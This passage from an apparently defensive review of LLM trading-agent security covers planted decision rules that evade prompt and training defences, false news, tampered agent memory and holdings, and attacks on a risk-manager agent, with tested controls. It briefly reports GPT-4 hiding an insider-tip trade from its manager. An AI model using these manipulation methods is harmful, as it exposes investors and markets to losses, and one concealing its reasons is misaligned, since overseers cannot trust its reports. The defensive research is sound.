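| All five | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

Wang and Saxena propose that the aggregator compares the false claim with the other analysts' reports and the real price indicators, so the trader receives a cautious summary instead of the original alarm. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until they seem to agree, and the trader acts on it. The claim appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three designs, so the chain and the aggregator changed how the trader responded to it but did not remove it.

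The experiment does not establish that cross-checking caused the difference. A chain of agents summarising a report may remove the named source or urgent wording that made some false reports effective, whether or not any agent compares the claim with other evidence. The trader also reads a full discussion in the debate design but only a short assessment in the aggregator design. Giving the trader an aggregator's summary of a debate would help to separate these explanations.

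The sample was also small. Each design faced one false text of each type on eight stocks, with five runs of each combination. With no attack, the aggregator design planned a trade on only one of the eight stocks. The ranking stays the same when each design is compared with its own unattacked decisions, so trading less than the single agent does not fully explain the aggregator design's low rate. But Wang and Saxena did not test whether the aggregator design would also have ignored a true report of an arrest. If it had, the 9% would be partly due to the system reacting too little to important news.

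Na and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in August 2026, finding that no multi-agent design was robust in general. They gave market data, social media posts and news to three separate analysts and combined the reports in four ways. The table shows how often false news, making up 10% of the news analyst's articles, moved a decision to the attacker's side:

| Design | GPT-4.1, towards selling | GPT-4.1, towards buying | Qwen3-235B, towards selling | Qwen3-235B, towards buying |
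|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1% | 44% | 4% | 43% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then one agent decides | 2% | 14% | 29% | 85% |
| Chain | 5% | 42% | 23% | 78% |
| One agent weighs the reports | 6% | 24% | 17% | 67% |

Majority voting was the best protection against false sales and, with GPT-4.1, the worst against false purchases. It did poorly against false purchases because at least one unaffected analyst already favoured buying on 45% of the days when the attacker could change a decision to "buy". On those days, the corrupted news analyst's vote was enough for a majority of two to one. When Na and colleagues corrupted two analysts instead of one, the rate rose from 44% to 69%.

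Almost none of the votes held without an attack led to a sale, so one corrupted analyst rarely had another analyst voting with it to sell. With GPT-4.1, the voting system neither bought nor sold on about 96% of days without an attack. Its resistance to false sales may therefore be due more to these analysts' tendency not to sell than to voting.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and Saxena's aggregator resembles Na and colleagues' design in which one agent weighs the reports, and with GPT-4.1 that design also kept the success rate of false news fairly low, at 6% and 24%. Across false news, injected instructions and an attack on one analyst's own instructions, all four of Na and colleagues' designs resisted better than a single agent when the attacker wanted a purchase. Attacks succeeded 29% to 48% of the time with GPT-4.1, compared with 70% for a single agent,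 and 60% to 82% with Qwen, compared with 88%. An operator can expect some protection from separate analysts, but should measure it for the model it uses and for both purchases and sales.

Debate also did poorly in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which had ten agents answer questions with two possible answers. When nine of the ten had instructions to mislead, debate gave the right answer 44% of the time, worse than guessing. When the agents instead placed bets in a simulated market without exchanging arguments, the figure was 60%. In a debate, a misleading argument can persuade agents who would have answered correctly on their own.

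### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Even without an attack, several forecasters can make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For independent forecasters, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. Dividing σ² by the actual variance gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise, known as the effective number of forecasters:

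n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten forecasters are equivalent to ten independent ones if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, but to only one if *r* is 1. As the number of forecasters, *n*, grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so adding more forecasters of the same kind soon stops helping.

Wang and Saxena's review of trading designs cites an estimate that ten language-model forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The estimate comes from Begin and colleagues' simulated market, where ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, had error correlations of 0.70, making them equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. Increasing the group from 5 to 40 agents left this effective number between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was no more accurate than one agent. In separate tests on four families of small models, the average correlation between copies of the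 same model was 0.68.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and their answers were already known, so this was not a test of forecasting. Models that learned the same misconceptions from similar training data would make the same mistakes, so the correlation may be higher than it would be for share prices. The figure of 1.4 is good evidence that copies of a model can be poor substitutes for independent forecasters, but an operator cannot use it to judge the value of a particular group.

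Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Developers commonly use some form of this training, so switching to another company's model may not remove the shared tendency.

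Mixing models still helped in the tests. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Making each model's output more random also lowered the correlation, but at the highest setting accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

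Evidence from real stocks is more discouraging. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large U.S.-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The models came from three companies and did not communicate. When all three recommended a trade in the same stock, they all said "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a market fall. A recommendation counted as correct if the stock had moved in the predicted direction about a month later. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent forecasters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

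Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to other systems. Zhang left out days on which any of the models advised holding the stock, when they may have disagreed most. When all three models give the same recommendation, they are bound to be right or wrong together, so the high correlation mostly reflects their shared tendency to recommend buying. That tendency is still a weakness for an operator, because a second or third model that already tends to recommend buying would do little to counter a false report that favours a purchase.

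*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on language-model forecasting has concentrated on accuracy, although the risk from using similar models depends on whether they make the same errors. An operator can measure this by recording which forecasters were wrong on each past question and calculating the correlation between every pair's errors. Because these records come from days without an attack, they probably understate how closely errors will be correlated when all the forecasters read the same false article.

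### What makes a verifier independent

The same reasoning applies to a verifier. Suppose a forecaster and a verifier each miss 20% of false reports, and their mistakes have correlation *r*. With *q* as the share that each one misses, the share that both miss is

q² + rq(1 − q).

If the forecaster's and verifier's mistakes are independent, 4% of false reports get past both. That share rises to 10% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.40, 15% at 0.68, and 19% at 0.96, where the verifier adds almost no protection.

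Using different evidence, such as a company filing or a statement from Larkmoor's customer, is probably the most important way to make forecasters and verifiers independent. Searching the same archive again is not enough. Every time the supervisor in Zhang and Stadie's AIA Forecaster replaced the agents' forecast with one closer to the attacker's aim, its own searches had found the same false article. The three analysts in the aggregator design also all read one feed. Wang and Saxena think confirmation from separate feeds would make the design stronger, but they have not tested this.

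A verifier from another model family can catch some reasoning mistakes that the forecaster would repeat. It is less useful against invented events, which a second model cannot check from memory either. The operator should check how often the two models are wrong together, because Zhang's results show that models from different vendors can still make the same errors.

Instructions also affect whether a model questions false news. Models that rarely doubted an invented event while forecasting did flag it when asked to filter passages, though they also flagged much genuine news. A verifier should therefore have a different task from the forecaster. It might list the claims a forecast depends on and look for independent confirmation of each one before seeing the forecaster's argument. Otherwise, it could end up debating the forecaster instead of checking the claims.

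The verifier also needs enough authority to affect the outcome, which a supervisor lacks if it detects weak sourcing but has no rule for acting on it. Too much authority is also a risk. In Na and colleagues' main trading system, the risk manager both enforced the safety rules and made the final decision. An attacker who could insert text into its input got the desired trade on 96% of days when aiming for a sale and 99% when aiming for a purchase, whatever the other agents had concluded.

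A verifier is safer if it can delay, reduce or block an order but not create one. An attacker who controlled it could not make the system buy or sell, but could still stop Larkmoor's operator from selling after real bad news. Because a blocked sale can also lose money, the system should send it to a person or to a second verifier with its own source of evidence.

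## Protecting the reasoning from evidence to forecast

A model can read true facts, keep to its assigned task and still reach a conclusion that an outsider has shaped. The outsider might supply a decision rule, change how the data looks or alter the system's saved records. An operator can check each step between the evidence and the forecast, but the checks protect the forecast only if their results can change it.

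### Planted decision rules

Suppose a web page has led Larkmoor's forecaster to treat any rise in inventories as a reason to sell. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, measured attacks of this kind on the tasks of detecting spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. The attacker could add text to the item being labelled but could not change the operator's instructions. The added text presented false criteria for the decision and a worked argument based on them, without ordering the model to change its task or answer.

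The tests, from January 2026, covered five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen3, Mistral 3.2, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. On at least one task, the attack changed more than 80% of each model's correct labels. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B, with and without the prompt-based defence that worked best against injected instructions:

| Task | Planted criteria, no defence | Planted criteria, with defence | Injected instructions, no defence | Injected instructions, with defence |
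|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 94% | 94% | 100% | 26% |
| Negative reviews | 94% | 94% | 100% | 2% |
| Spam emails | 96% | 96% | 100% | 68% |

Liu, Tang and Tung also tested two defences that retrain the model. StruQ trains it to follow only instructions that arrive in a separate channel, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Planted criteria still succeeded against StruQ in 47% to 59% of cases. They succeeded against SecAlign in 15% of cases for comments, 23% for reviews and 55% for spam, so this kind of training may give some protection.

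These defences check whether a model has abandoned its task, but a model following planted criteria is still doing its task. In a separate test, the operator's prompt also required a particular output format. Gemma used that format in 98% of cases under planted criteria, but in at most 49% under any of six attacks that used injected instructions.

The worked argument ended with the wrong label, so the model may sometimes have copied the conclusion without adopting the criteria. When Liu, Tang and Tung planted only the criteria, 46% to 58% of Gemma's correct labels still changed. They did not test market forecasts, where the effect could be smaller because a forecaster weighs several passages and the planted text would be in only one of them.

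### Changes in how data looks

The way data is presented can influence a model even when nobody states a rule. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which language models set the prices of competing products over 300 rounds. They changed the number format, the order of the firms or the commentary in the market data that one firm's model received. Demand followed the same formula throughout, so the commentary contained no information about demand.

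Lee and Park measured the outcome with an index of the firms' average profit:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when profits match those of ordinary competition, 1 when the firms earn as much as if they set prices jointly, and negative when they earn less than under competition.

| Data given to one firm's model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
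|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prices written as words | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Firms listed by price | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| One pessimistic sentence added | −1.95 | −1.88 | −0.41 |

The pessimistic sentence had by far the largest effect, which was similar across all five runs for each model. The effects of format and order varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to establish them for these three models. In tests on three small open models, neutral sentences in the same place had much less effect than the pessimistic one, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. The evidence that added commentary shifts a model's prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that format or order alone does so.

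Deleting the commentary brought the index back to about its normal level for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 0.08 for GPT-4o. Telling the model to keep its price within set limits, and correcting any price outside them, was much less effective. The index stayed between −1.09 and −1.60, and for Haiku it was lower than with no defence. But a share-price forecaster can't delete all commentary, because some of it contains real news.

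Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give a general test for this kind of failure. Let *q* be the user's question, *d* the data, *J* the model's decision and δ a change to the data that should not affect the correct answer. The decision should then satisfy

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data after the change. For Larkmoor, δ could be a new order of the same passages, or "$1.2 million" in place of "$1,200,000". The difficulty lies in deciding which changes are irrelevant. A sentence about weak demand was irrelevant in Lee and Park's simulation but could matter a great deal for Larkmoor. Qu and colleagues also point out that defences which restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL and Progent, do not enforce this property. A biased judgement can lead to an order that the agent is fully entitled to place.

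### Saved strategy, notes and account records

An attacker with access to the system's files can corrupt its reasoning more directly. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered two trading agents' strategy instructions, their stored trade records and their reported holdings. One agent chose its own steps and the other followed a fixed sequence. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a simulation of October 2025 that had no trading costs. The paper does not name the language model behind either agent.

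| What the attacker altered | Return of the agent that chose its own steps | Return of the agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Stored trade records | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Reported holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

In the last test, the first agent kept reading that it owned none of one stock, so it kept buying more. This raised its return in a rising market, but its largest position grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. The second agent kept reading that it still owned shares, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent built up an ever larger short position in a rising market. An operator who watched only returns would have missed the first failure. One month is too short to estimate typical losses, but the test shows how one false record can lead an agent to repeat the same mistake.

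An agent can also lose track of its holdings even when nobody has altered the records. In another test, Yan and colleagues supplied false prices for three days. The agent bought nine Apple shares on the first day and sold them on the second, but still listed them as holdings on the third.

The operator can protect the strategy by keeping the approved text and its hash where the agent can't change them. Before each forecast, a program hashes the current text and stops the run if the result differs from the stored hash.

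Notes change more often, so each one needs its own check. A program outside the model can store every note with an authentication code, a short value that it computes from the note and a secret key. If each code also covers the code before it, the notes form a chain:

code for note *t* = MAC(key, note *t*, code for note *t* − 1),

where MAC is the function that computes the code. Anyone who changes, removes or reorders an earlier note breaks the chain, unless they have the key. The operator should keep the latest code in a separate place, because otherwise an attacker could delete the most recent notes without breaking anything.

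A valid code shows only that nobody altered the note after the system wrote it. A note based on the false report about Larkmoor would still have a valid code. So each note also needs the source identifiers described earlier and an expiry date, after which the system must look for evidence again.

For holdings, the program can ignore the agent's memory and calculate

current holding = opening holding + shares bought − shares sold

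from the broker's confirmations. If the broker's records give 300 Larkmoor shares and the agent's notes give none, the system should stop before it places another order. In Yan and colleagues' test, the true trades remained in a separate log, so a comparison with it would have revealed the false holdings. They recommend verifying the agent's state but did not test a method. Ren and colleagues found no study that deliberately introduced errors and then measured whether a comparison with a broker's records caught them.

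### Decision criteria outside the retrieved text

The operator can list the decision criteria before any news arrives and store them with the strategy. The model then looks for evidence on each criterion, and a program rejects any reason that isn't on the list. For Larkmoor, the list might include orders, revenue, debt and the ratio of inventories to orders. It would not include a rule that any rise in inventories means "sell". Repeating the criteria in the prompt is probably not enough, because the prompt-based defences did little against planted criteria in January 2026.

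de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared rules in a prompt with rules in code. In their May 2026 study for the Spanish bank Santander, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, handled 300 invented cases such as credit applications and fraud alerts. It could approve a case, approve it with conditions, decline it, defer it or pass it to a person. In one version, the model interpreted a written policy. In the other, code decided the clear-cut cases, for example by declining any case with a sanctions warning and a risk score above 0.9. Code also sent back explanations that were too short or repetitive.

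With the coded rules, accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, and the share of deferrals that gave a reviewer too little information fell from 27% to 7%. Both results probably overstate the benefit. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same variables that the code used, and automatically gave full marks to deferrals written by the code. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote in the coded version were still uninformative. After correction for multiple comparisons, chance could also explain the overall fall from 27% to 7%.

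Coded rules do not protect the cases they leave to the model. Reordering the fields and softening the wording changed 33% of decisions with the written policy and 26% with the coded rules, which decided about a third of cases. When information was removed from the files, accuracy with the coded rules fell to 39%, although most deferrals still included an explanation of what was missing. The study supports moving clear rules into code, but it included no attacker, so it does not show how well this resists manipulation.

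### Tying claims to passages and redoing the arithmetic

The model can list each claim behind its forecast with an exact quotation and the identifier of the passage it came from. A program confirms that the passage contains the quotation, and a second model judges whether the quotation supports the claim. The list would show that the planted inventory rule came from a web page. The false report about Larkmoor's customer would pass both checks, because the passage does contain the claim.

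Linking claims to passages can also reveal that a forecast is based on a single new article. Zhang and Stadie propose this use but have not tested it. Only two of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed test whether an answer is based on the evidence the system retrieved for it.

Calculations belong in ordinary code. The model extracts the numbers and names the calculation, and a program does the arithmetic. Suppose Larkmoor's inventories rose from $50 million to $60 million while its orders rose by 35%. The program calculates

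(60/50) / 1.35 ≈ 0.89,

so inventories fell by about 11% relative to orders. By the operator's criterion, this is no reason to sell. The check would also catch a false step in a planted calculation, but it can't correct a false number that the model has faithfully copied. None of the attack studies above measured how much this check helps.

### Removing a source or reordering the data

An operator can also test the forecast's reasons without reading the explanation. If F is the forecast from all the evidence and F₋ᵢ is the forecast without passage *i*, the influence of that passage is

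F − F₋ᵢ.

Suppose the forecast for Larkmoor is −1.8% with all five passages and +1.2% without the report on the customer. The report's influence is then −3.0 percentage points. If removing any other passage moves the forecast by less than half a point, the sale depends entirely on the report. Removing the web page with the planted inventory rule would show that rule's influence in the same way.

The test has to allow for chance. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 4,700 reruns, in which the strongest models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. The operator should therefore compare medians of several runs. With five passages and five runs for each removal, this takes 25 extra forecasts. The system should also remove all known copies of a report together. If it removes only one of two copies, the other can keep the forecast from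 changing, which makes both look harmless.

The test only identifies the claim that needs confirmation. A true report can also have a large influence, as the first news of a lost customer would.

Reordering the passages also tests whether the forecast depends on their order. In Zhang and Stadie's test with two opposed articles, the forecast followed the attacker's preferred article in 44% of cases when that article came first and in 35% when it came second. If Larkmoor's forecast changes from a rise to a fall after a reshuffle, and repeated runs rule out chance, the operator has a good reason not to trade on it. But reordering won't expose a false report that sways the forecast equally in any position. These studies used removal and reordering to measure influence and did not test them as routine defences.

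### An independent check of the conclusion

A verifier can check whether the forecast follows from the evidence. It should receive the operator's criteria, the extracted claims and the recalculated numbers, but not the forecast. It should not receive the full web pages either, since a rule planted in them could influence it too. The verifier decides which direction the claims support, and a program compares its answer with the forecast. The verifier can share the forecaster's errors, so this check also depends on how independent the two models are.

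The table applies all the checks to the two attacks on Larkmoor:

| Check | Planted inventory rule | False report about the customer | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in code | Rejects the rule | Accepts the lost customer as a valid reason | Tested on invented bank cases, without an attacker |
| Claims tied to passages | Traces the rule to a web page | Finds a passage that supports the claim | Proposed against false news |
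| Arithmetic in code | Shows that inventories fell relative to orders | Calculates correctly from a false fact | Not tested in the attack studies |
| One source removed | Reveals the page's influence | Reveals the report's influence | Used to measure influence, not tested as a defence |
| Data reordered | May find nothing | May find nothing | Used to measure influence, not tested as a defence |
| Independent check | Finds that the conclusion does not follow | Finds that the conclusion follows | Proposed |

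The model's internal activity may provide another warning. Liu and colleagues found that models' attention to the operator's instructions fell when the input contained planted criteria. Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models, and these separated attacked from normal inputs perfectly in their tests. But they used the same kinds of attack for training and testing, and did not test whether the classifiers could distinguish manipulation from legitimate commentary. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

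### Doubts that don't change the forecast

A model's explanation can mention a problem with the evidence without that problem changing its forecast. Zhang and Stadie used another model to review the 614 explanations that their three inexpensive models wrote after seeing two opposed articles. Most explanations (83%) mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction of the forecast. Explanations that mentioned the conflict came with a decisive number just as often as those that did not.

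When the researchers placed a fabricated article in the evidence, the supervisor in their version of the AIA Forecaster noted in 29% of runs that only one wire report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But it replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs, because it needed high confidence to do so.

Letting the supervisor override the agents more often would not necessarily help. When the system searched for its own evidence, the supervisor replaced the agents' average forecast in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction the attacker wanted. The supervisor instead needs a rule that makes the system more cautious when evidence is weak.

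### Turning a doubt into a range or no forecast

Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source, but they have not tested one. A binding version could work as follows:

1. A program records whether a second, independent source has confirmed the main event behind the forecast.
2. If no source has, the system makes the forecast again without any reports of that event.
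3. The system reports the range between the two forecasts instead of a single number.
4. It buys only if the whole range is above +1%, and sells only if the whole range is below −1%.
5. If the range is wider than a limit set in advance, the system gives no forecast and asks a person to investigate.

For Larkmoor, the range is −1.8% to +1.2%, so the system places no order. If the operator's limit is two percentage points, the system also gives no forecast. The range shows only how much the forecast depends on an unconfirmed event. It is not a confidence interval, and the true return could easily fall outside it.

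The program should complete the first step for every forecast, because running it only when the supervisor wrote down doubts would have missed 71% of the attacked runs. An operator who also wants to use those doubts should first measure how often the supervisor raises them about genuine news. Ren and colleagues describe FinAbstain, a system that makes no forecast when evidence is thin. Its accuracy improved on the forecasts it did make, but this doesn't show how it would respond to an attacker.

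The rule gives an attacker a new way to interfere, because a single dramatic report could stop Larkmoor's operator from buying even if nobody confirms it. The operator could instead use the forecast without the report, but if the report is a true exclusive, ignoring it has the same cost as waiting for confirmation. Caps on position size can limit the loss in either case.

### When the explanation is not the reason

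A serious objection to checking written reasoning is that the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Ren and colleagues review several studies that support this. In one, the inputs that models said mattered in financial classification tasks did not match those that changed their answers. In another, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the reason from its manager. In Alpha Arena, where six leading models traded real money, one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

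The objection applies most strongly to tying claims to passages and to using a verifier that reads the forecaster's explanation, because a model could cite sound evidence for a forecast that came from a planted rule. Removing or reordering the evidence avoids this problem because it measures how the forecast changes in response.

Explanations can still be useful leads. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, most explanations cited the invented event, which did have a large effect. An operator can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by removing its source first, which takes less work than removing every source in turn.

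The operator can also have code calculate the forecast from the model's stated judgements. For Larkmoor, the model would estimate π, the probability that the report is true, and the program would apply the earlier formula:

−6π + 1.3(1 − π).

A probability of 42% gives a forecast of −1.8%. The record then shows how the system calculated this forecast, but not why the model chose 42%. The operator can also have the program cap the probability of any unconfirmed report at 10%. The forecast is then about +0.6%, and the system places no order.

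## Limits on trades enforced outside the model

If a false report gets past the earlier checks and misleads the forecaster, a last layer can limit the damage without checking whether the report is true. A program between the model and the broker uses the account's actual positions and the broker's prices to test each order against fixed rules, and reduces or blocks any order that breaks one.

An attacker who publishes a false report about Larkmoor can change the forecast, but can't directly change the number of shares in the account or the price the broker quotes. The report can still move the price if enough people trade on it, as they did with Emulex. The program should take both numbers from the broker, not from the agent's notes. In Yan and colleagues' test, an agent with a false record of its holdings kept selling until it had lost 61%. A position cap based on the true trades would have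 stopped it much earlier.

Checks on an agent's actions are weaker when they depend on a model. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each action with fixed rules and then uses a language model to judge it. The system blocks actions the judge rates as unsafe, but if the judge is uncertain, the agent sees the evidence and can still go ahead. On 107 attacks against a GPT-4o-mini agent doing tasks such as lending and insurance, the system cut the attack success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%. It can recognise a suspicious request that a position limit would allow. However, an attacker may be able to mislead the judge as well as the agent, while a cap on order size applies regardless of what the attacker writes.

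### Caps, loss limits, stop-losses and halts

Suppose Larkmoor's shares cost $50, so the 300 shares in the account are worth $15,000. The table shows how four kinds of limit could work, with invented thresholds:

| Limit | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on position change | The agent tries to sell all 300 shares | Reduces the order to the permitted size |
| Loss limit | The account has lost $450, or 3% of the position | Stops the agent from trading and keeps the shares |
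| Stop-loss | The price falls 3%, to $48.50 | Sells all 300 shares |
| Rapid halt | The price falls unusually far within a minute | Freezes new orders for ten minutes |

A loss limit and a stop-loss can have the same threshold but opposite effects, because one prevents further sales and the other causes one.

The halt has to work without calling the model, because the model may be too slow. A program that only compares prices can react almost at once. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, at more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. Such an agent could have made at most three or four decisions during the 16 minutes in which Emulex's price collapsed.

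### A cap tied to trust in the evidence

A fixed cap treats a company filing and an anonymous post alike. An operator can instead let the permitted change depend on how well the evidence has been confirmed:

largest change = buying power × maximum change × trust score.

The trust score runs from 0 to 1. With $20,000 of buying power, a maximum change of 20% and a score of 0.2 for an unconfirmed report, the largest change is

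$20,000 × 0.20 × 0.2 = $800.

These numbers are only illustrative. With the cap, the false report about Larkmoor could make the system sell only 16 shares at $50 each, instead of 300. In Wang and Saxena's attack benchmark, each false report led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. If the price then moved 10% against it, the agent would lose about $1,600 without the cap and $80 with it.

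A program should calculate the score from the origin checks and the number of independent sources, because a persuasive report could raise a score chosen by the model. The program also needs a list of the evidence an order depends on. The removal test described earlier can identify that evidence.

The cap has to cover all trades based on the same event. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a new version of the story every hour, and five versions would move $4,000. A daily limit on the total change would also help if the program failed to recognise two reports as versions of one story.

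Even at full trust, the formula limits the change to $4,000. This limit matters most when an attacker has taken over a trusted source, because a false report from that source may receive a high score. Wang and Saxena recommend fixed rules like this, such as never putting more than 2% of a portfolio into a new position, but they have not tested a cap tied to trust.

A cap reduces the profit from true reports in the same proportion as the loss from false ones. If Larkmoor really has lost its customer, the operator can sell only 16 shares until a second source confirms the news. The cap keeps one mistake from using up most of the account, but it doesn't make trading on unconfirmed reports profitable.

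### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

A small order can still contribute to a crash if thousands of accounts place it at the same moment. In 2026 Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which up to 800 agents traded one stock, and tested which controls prevented a crash.

They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model saw 108 market situations three times and chose each time whether to buy, sell or hold. The situations covered three stocks and nine recent price changes between −6% and +6%. The model had either just bought its 300 shares or was already down 3% on them. Half of the situations included a false report, with no named source, that the company was under investigation.

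DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and it was already losing money on its shares. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

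The simulated agents bought and sold with these measured probabilities. Each started with 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. The stock had a true value of $100 throughout the simulated hour. Other traders, who knew this value, bought whenever the price was lower and sold whenever it was higher. Each second, the price changed by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise,

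where λ is the effect of one share on the price. It started at $0.0004 and could rise fivefold when prices became volatile, because real markets also absorb large orders less easily at such times.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks occurred:

- A false report reached about 93% of the agents. With no agents in the market, it lowered the price by 0.1%.
- An investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 2.6%.
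- An investor sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 9.2%. This imitated the "flash crash" of May 2010, when U.S. share prices plunged and recovered within the hour.

Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with different random noise. They measured drawdown as the deepest fall below $100 during the hour and counted a drawdown of at least 5% as a flash crash.

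With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% with 200 agents. With 300 or more, every run crashed, whichever model the agents followed. An attacker who had sold the stock short before publishing the report would have profited from the fall, while the investors who owned 400 agents lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings.

The speed of the sales explains much of the damage. The traders who know the true value buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100. When someone sells at a steady rate, the price settles roughly where these purchases match the sales:

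fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 shares a second, which gives a fall of $2.50, close to the simulated 2.6%. The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares, but those that see the report sell within four minutes. That is about 470 shares a second, enough for a fall of almost $6. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because the orders came in blocks of 300 shares and λ rose as the price fell.

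### What each control prevented

Wang and Saxena then added three controls. A rapid halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by three standard deviations within 60 seconds, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a one-minute price change in a calm market. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. A corroboration rule let agents act on a report only if a second source had confirmed it, and the false report had no second source.

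The table shows the average drawdown when 400 agents followed DeepSeek's decisions. The other two models gave almost the same results after the false report.

| Controls | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Rapid halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
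| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration worked best against the false report because no agent acted on the report. Corroboration had no effect on the two large sales, because the agents were reacting to a falling price and had no report to confirm. DeepSeek agents sold once their positions were losing money, which lowered the price further and led others to sell. Luna's agents ignored price changes and did not deepen either fall.

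Corroboration also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, 88% of runs still crashed. This is roughly in line with the earlier results, in which 200 agents without any controls crashed the market in 92% of runs. With the halt and hard limits also in place, no run crashed even when corroboration failed for half of the agents.

The hard limits did not stop the first sales after the false report, because the agents sold before they had lost any money. Once those sales had pushed the price down by about 3%, the limits stopped the remaining agents, but 6% of runs still crashed.

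U.S. exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. In the simulation, this safeguard did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the false report, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

### Why stop-losses made the crashes worse

When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and the sales by those agents pushed still more past theirs. If all 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares within a second, the price would fall by

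120,000 × $0.0004 = $48,

even before the rise in λ. The rapid halt didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the halt turned on, the largest sale still led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

The simulation probably exaggerates how far the price would fall, because every agent had the same threshold. Real investors choose different thresholds, which would spread out their sales. A stop-loss can also be reasonable for a single small investor whose orders barely affect the price. But it lets an attacker force a sale near the lowest price by causing a brief fall. A stop-loss on Emulex would have triggered a sale during the hoax, although the shares closed that day at more than twice their low.

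A loss limit can keep an investor in a stock that continues to fall. Wang and Saxena tested this risk with true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the stock's new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

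This answers the objection when many agents would otherwise sell together. But the investors still bear the 8% loss, and anyone who sold first would have avoided part of it. In a real market, the price might also keep falling for days. An operator could therefore let a person approve a sale after the loss limit has stopped the agent.

### The cost of false halts

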